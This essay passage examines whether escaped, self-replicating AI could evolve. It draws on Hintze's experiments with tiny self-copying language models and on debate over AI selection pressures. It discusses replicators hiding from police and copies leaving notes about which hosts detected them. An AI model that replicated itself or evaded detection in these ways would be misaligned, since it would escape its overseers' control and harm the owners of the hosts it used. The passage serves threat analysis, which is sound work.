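The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like breeding domestic animals. People decide which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones, as farmers chose docile cattle. The more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that evolved in wild animals.

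This is a good answer for commercial models, but an escaped replicator has no breeder. Human Progress, summarizing Boudry's argument, advises against creating AI that evolves in uncontrolled, competitive environments. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) goes further and calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures", in software as well as in living things. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about AI under human control, which excludes a replicator hiding from the police.

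A more basic obstacle to evolution is that natural selection needs inherited differences, and a copied weight file is identical to the original. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life, concludes that a model that spreads this way replicates but cannot evolve. Hintze also tested several other ways a language model might reproduce.

In one test, a tiny model wrote out a program that trained its offspring, and its occasional copying errors served as mutations. Hintze started with 100 models that produced exact copies only 5.5 percent of the time. After 16 generations, their descendants did so 92 percent of the time. In another test, a line of tiny models had to carry instructions for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The line reached a perfect score in 107 steps, after 1.25 hours on one graphics chip.

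Evolution worked much less well when the weights themselves mutated. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. None came close to a perfect score in the same game, and at the highest rate most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program. Twelve populations at that rate survived because a chance change in each had turned part of the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. This switched mutation off, so every later child was an exact copy.

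Unlike organisms, a language model can copy itself perfectly. Selection may favor perfect copying because most mutations are harmful, but a population that copies itself perfectly stops adapting. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out.

Reproducing by training offspring would also be slow for large models. After about two days of training on an H200 chip, the child of a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored roughly a third as far above chance as its parent. Hintze estimates that training 100 children to a higher standard would take four and a half years on one top gaming graphics card. He concludes that large, capable models will not reproduce this way for now, but that people could already evolve a tiny replicator to exploit a particular security flaw.

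He did not test a model that copies its weights and then trains the copy further on inherited material. That might avoid both the high cost and the lack of variation.

More simply, agents could inherit text, such as the notes that helped later copies in Anthropic's device experiments. A copy could also leave notes about which hosts removed it quickly and which never detected it. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that agents made of a few text files could quickly become more dangerous through this kind of evolution.

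Such changes may not accumulate reliably. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that proposes changes to its own methods, tests them and undoes the failures, but they note that self-modification often breaks things that used to work. An agent might do better to stop changing, as twelve of Hintze's populations did. Defenders could then learn to recognize it and close the security holes it used. But Conficker survived for years after it stopped changing in 2009, on computers that nobody was looking after.
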